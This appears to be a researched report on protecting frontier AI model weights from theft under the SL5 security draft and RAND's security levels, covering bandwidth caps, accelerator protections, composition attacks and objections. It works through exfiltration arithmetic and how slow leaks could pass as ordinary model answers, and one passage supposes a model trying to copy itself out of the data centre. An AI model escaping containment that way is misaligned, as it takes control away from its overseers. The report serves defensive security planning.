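As an invented example, suppose a model's weights take up 1 terabyte. The time needed to steal them is their size divided by the speed of the connection:

- At 1 megabyte per second: 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days
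- At 100 kilobytes per second: 10¹² ÷ 10⁵ = 10,000,000 seconds, or about 116 days

With the lower cap, the developer has almost four months to discover the theft. But a thief might not need the whole terabyte. RAND warns that models still work reasonably well when each weight is stored in only four bits. It adds that a quarter of the weights of a mixture-of-experts model might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. If the weights in the example use 16 bits each, the times fall sharply:

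| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 MB per second | At 100 kB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 1,000 GB | 12 days | 116 days |
| A four-bit version | 250 GB | 3 days | 29 days |
| A quarter of the four-bit version | 62.5 GB | 17 hours | 7 days |

RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the weights are at least ten times smaller than they really are when setting a cap.

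A thief could also avoid attention by using only a small part of the permitted traffic. At a tenth of the lower cap, the smallest theft in the table would take 72 days, and the extra traffic might look like ordinary answers from the model.

The developer could lower the cap, but that would make the model less useful. For the smallest theft to take ten years, the cap would have to be about 200 bytes per second. If a token of text averages four bytes, the whole enclave could send out only 50 tokens per second, compared with 25,000 under a cap of 100 kilobytes per second.

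RAND suggests that at SL4, the network connections together might carry no more than 5 per cent of the weights' size per year, which is 50 gigabytes for the one-terabyte model in the example. At SL5, it would allow no more than 50 gigabytes to leave the isolated network each month by any route. That is twelve times the SL4 allowance for this model, although several people have to approve each transfer. One of RAND's options for SL3 gives individual researchers 1 gigabyte a month each and limits the number of accounts to, say, 50. An intruder who took over all 50 accounts could remove 600 gigabytes in a year.

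Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to manage with less bandwidth. The developer can remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combine results before sending them, or move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. The model could also send a short plan for an experiment to a weaker model outside, which would run it.

A cap cannot protect small secrets. In *Security*, a talk given before the draft appeared, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that a valuable research idea may be only a couple of lines of code. A cap cannot protect the key to the weights either, and that key is all that a thief who intercepted the encrypted disks would need. The draft also acknowledges that the cap works only while the weights are much larger than the outputs that staff need, which might not remain true if small models become dangerous.

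RAND's experts disagreed strongly about rate limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal work. Others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously hamper legitimate users.

### Requirements for AI chips

The draft assumes that an attacker may control the host computer and may even reach the accelerator, the chip that runs the model. It asks for accelerators with the following features:

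- **Memory isolation that the accelerator controls.** The accelerator must shut the host out before it decrypts any data, and the host must have no way to override this.
- **Encrypted links.** Accelerators must encrypt everything they send each other, and must verify each other's identity without relying on the host.
- **Tamper protection.** This must cover the computing cores and memory, where data are unencrypted, as well as the part that stores the keys. The chip might erase its data if it detects tampering.
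- **Checks on code.** The accelerator must run only signed code, including the small programs that perform each step of a model's calculations.

NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs meet only part of this list. They can encrypt the links between GPUs, but Thiergart and colleagues point out that the GPUs' memory isolation and code verification depend on a trusted execution environment in the CPU, and that NVIDIA's guarantee excludes physical attacks. The newer Vera Rubin platform, which the draft does not discuss, also relies on a CPU.

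Thiergart and colleagues also point out that signed code alone does not prevent a *composition attack*, in which a hostile host combines approved operations in a harmful order. Suppose the developer has signed one operation that copies data within the accelerator's memory and another that sends out finished answers. Both would pass the signature check, but the host could use the first to copy some of the weights to where answers are stored, and the second to send them out.

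The draft describes two possible remedies. The first is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the CPU from the trusted computing base. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware checks that operations arrive in an approved sequence, so it would reject the unexpected copy in the example. The design addresses both the dependence on the CPU and the composition attack, but a chip maker would have to build it into a product.

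The second remedy uses *fused kernels*. A kernel is a program that runs on the accelerator, and a fused kernel combines several operations into one, so the host can start it but cannot rearrange its steps. The developer would allow only kernels it had verified could not leak data, alone or in combination. It could do this without a chip maker's help, though its software would become more complicated. Using fewer, larger kernels should also reduce the total delay from NVIDIA's confidential mode, which slows each command.

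Fused kernels would not give a Blackwell GPU control over its own memory, and neither remedy protects a chip from someone who opens it. Both also work better for a model that repeats the same calculation than for research in which the calculations keep changing. Thiergart and colleagues list the use of these remedies in training, fine-tuning and interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings) as an open question.

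### Objections to the draft

The rule about physical media could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because the sites have to combine their updates to the weights frequently. If they did this every ten seconds (another invented figure), they would exchange updates 8,640 times a day, while a daily delivery of disks would allow one exchange. Thiergart and colleagues accept that distributed training may be infeasible under their rule. They suggest that some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, might work with daily exchanges, but call the idea speculative. They would also reconsider the rule if someone showed that long-distance connections could withstand attacks by a state. Otherwise, a developer would probably have to fit each large training run into one building.

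Research would also slow down, because engineers could not experiment freely with code that reads the weights. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging and interpretability research give users full access to the weights. Thiergart argued in 2025 that US security clearances take too long for AI companies, where many technical staff are not US citizens, and that the government's usual way of dividing up information would reduce productivity too much. Engineers would also resist moving to a remote data centre.

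The draft addresses some of these concerns. It puts strict controls on the enclaves but allows faster experimentation in the rest of the SL5 Network. Staff could work from secure offices in cities such as San Francisco, and companies would vet their own employees, with deeper checks for people closer to the weights. These arrangements should reduce the delays, but the draft doesn't test or estimate how much slower research would be.

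Chip makers are a harder problem because they have to design security features into a chip years before it goes on sale. The task force wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether suitable accelerators will exist by then, so they recommend that developers start negotiating with chip makers now. Fused kernels could help in the meantime, but only against composition attacks.

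Some experts doubt that any company can keep out a determined state. RAND heard opinions ranging from the view that SL3 measures would stop every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder the most capable ones. The draft leaves open whether private background checks are good enough and whether a company can credibly certify its own buildings. Government help would give companies better vetting and access to encryption equipment that only governments and their contractors can buy. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the US government should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than leave it to the companies.

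Thiergart makes a more modest case for the effort, arguing that stronger security would make attacks much more expensive even if it could not stop all of them. It would also help contain a model that tried to copy itself out of the data centre. Thiergart does not believe any system could contain a superintelligent model indefinitely, but thinks strong containment could give people time to find a better solution.

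### How secure the laboratories are

Anthropic and OpenAI published policies in 2023 that link a model's safeguards to its capabilities. RAND observed in 2024 that such policies had not yet included concrete security plans. Senior security staff from both companies contributed to the SL5 draft, but contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it, and it does not bind their employers.

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were completing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps working on parts of SL4. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, in which two unnamed people said that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, which is meant to stop criminals but not state hackers. Both accounts are informal, but if they are right, the two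 companies made limited progress in eighteen months and have yet to reach the two most difficult levels.

The task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, so they would need the buildings and chips in place before they decide. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, states that on the current path SL5 will probably arrive only after AI systems have begun to automate AI research. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, according to Thiergart and colleagues.
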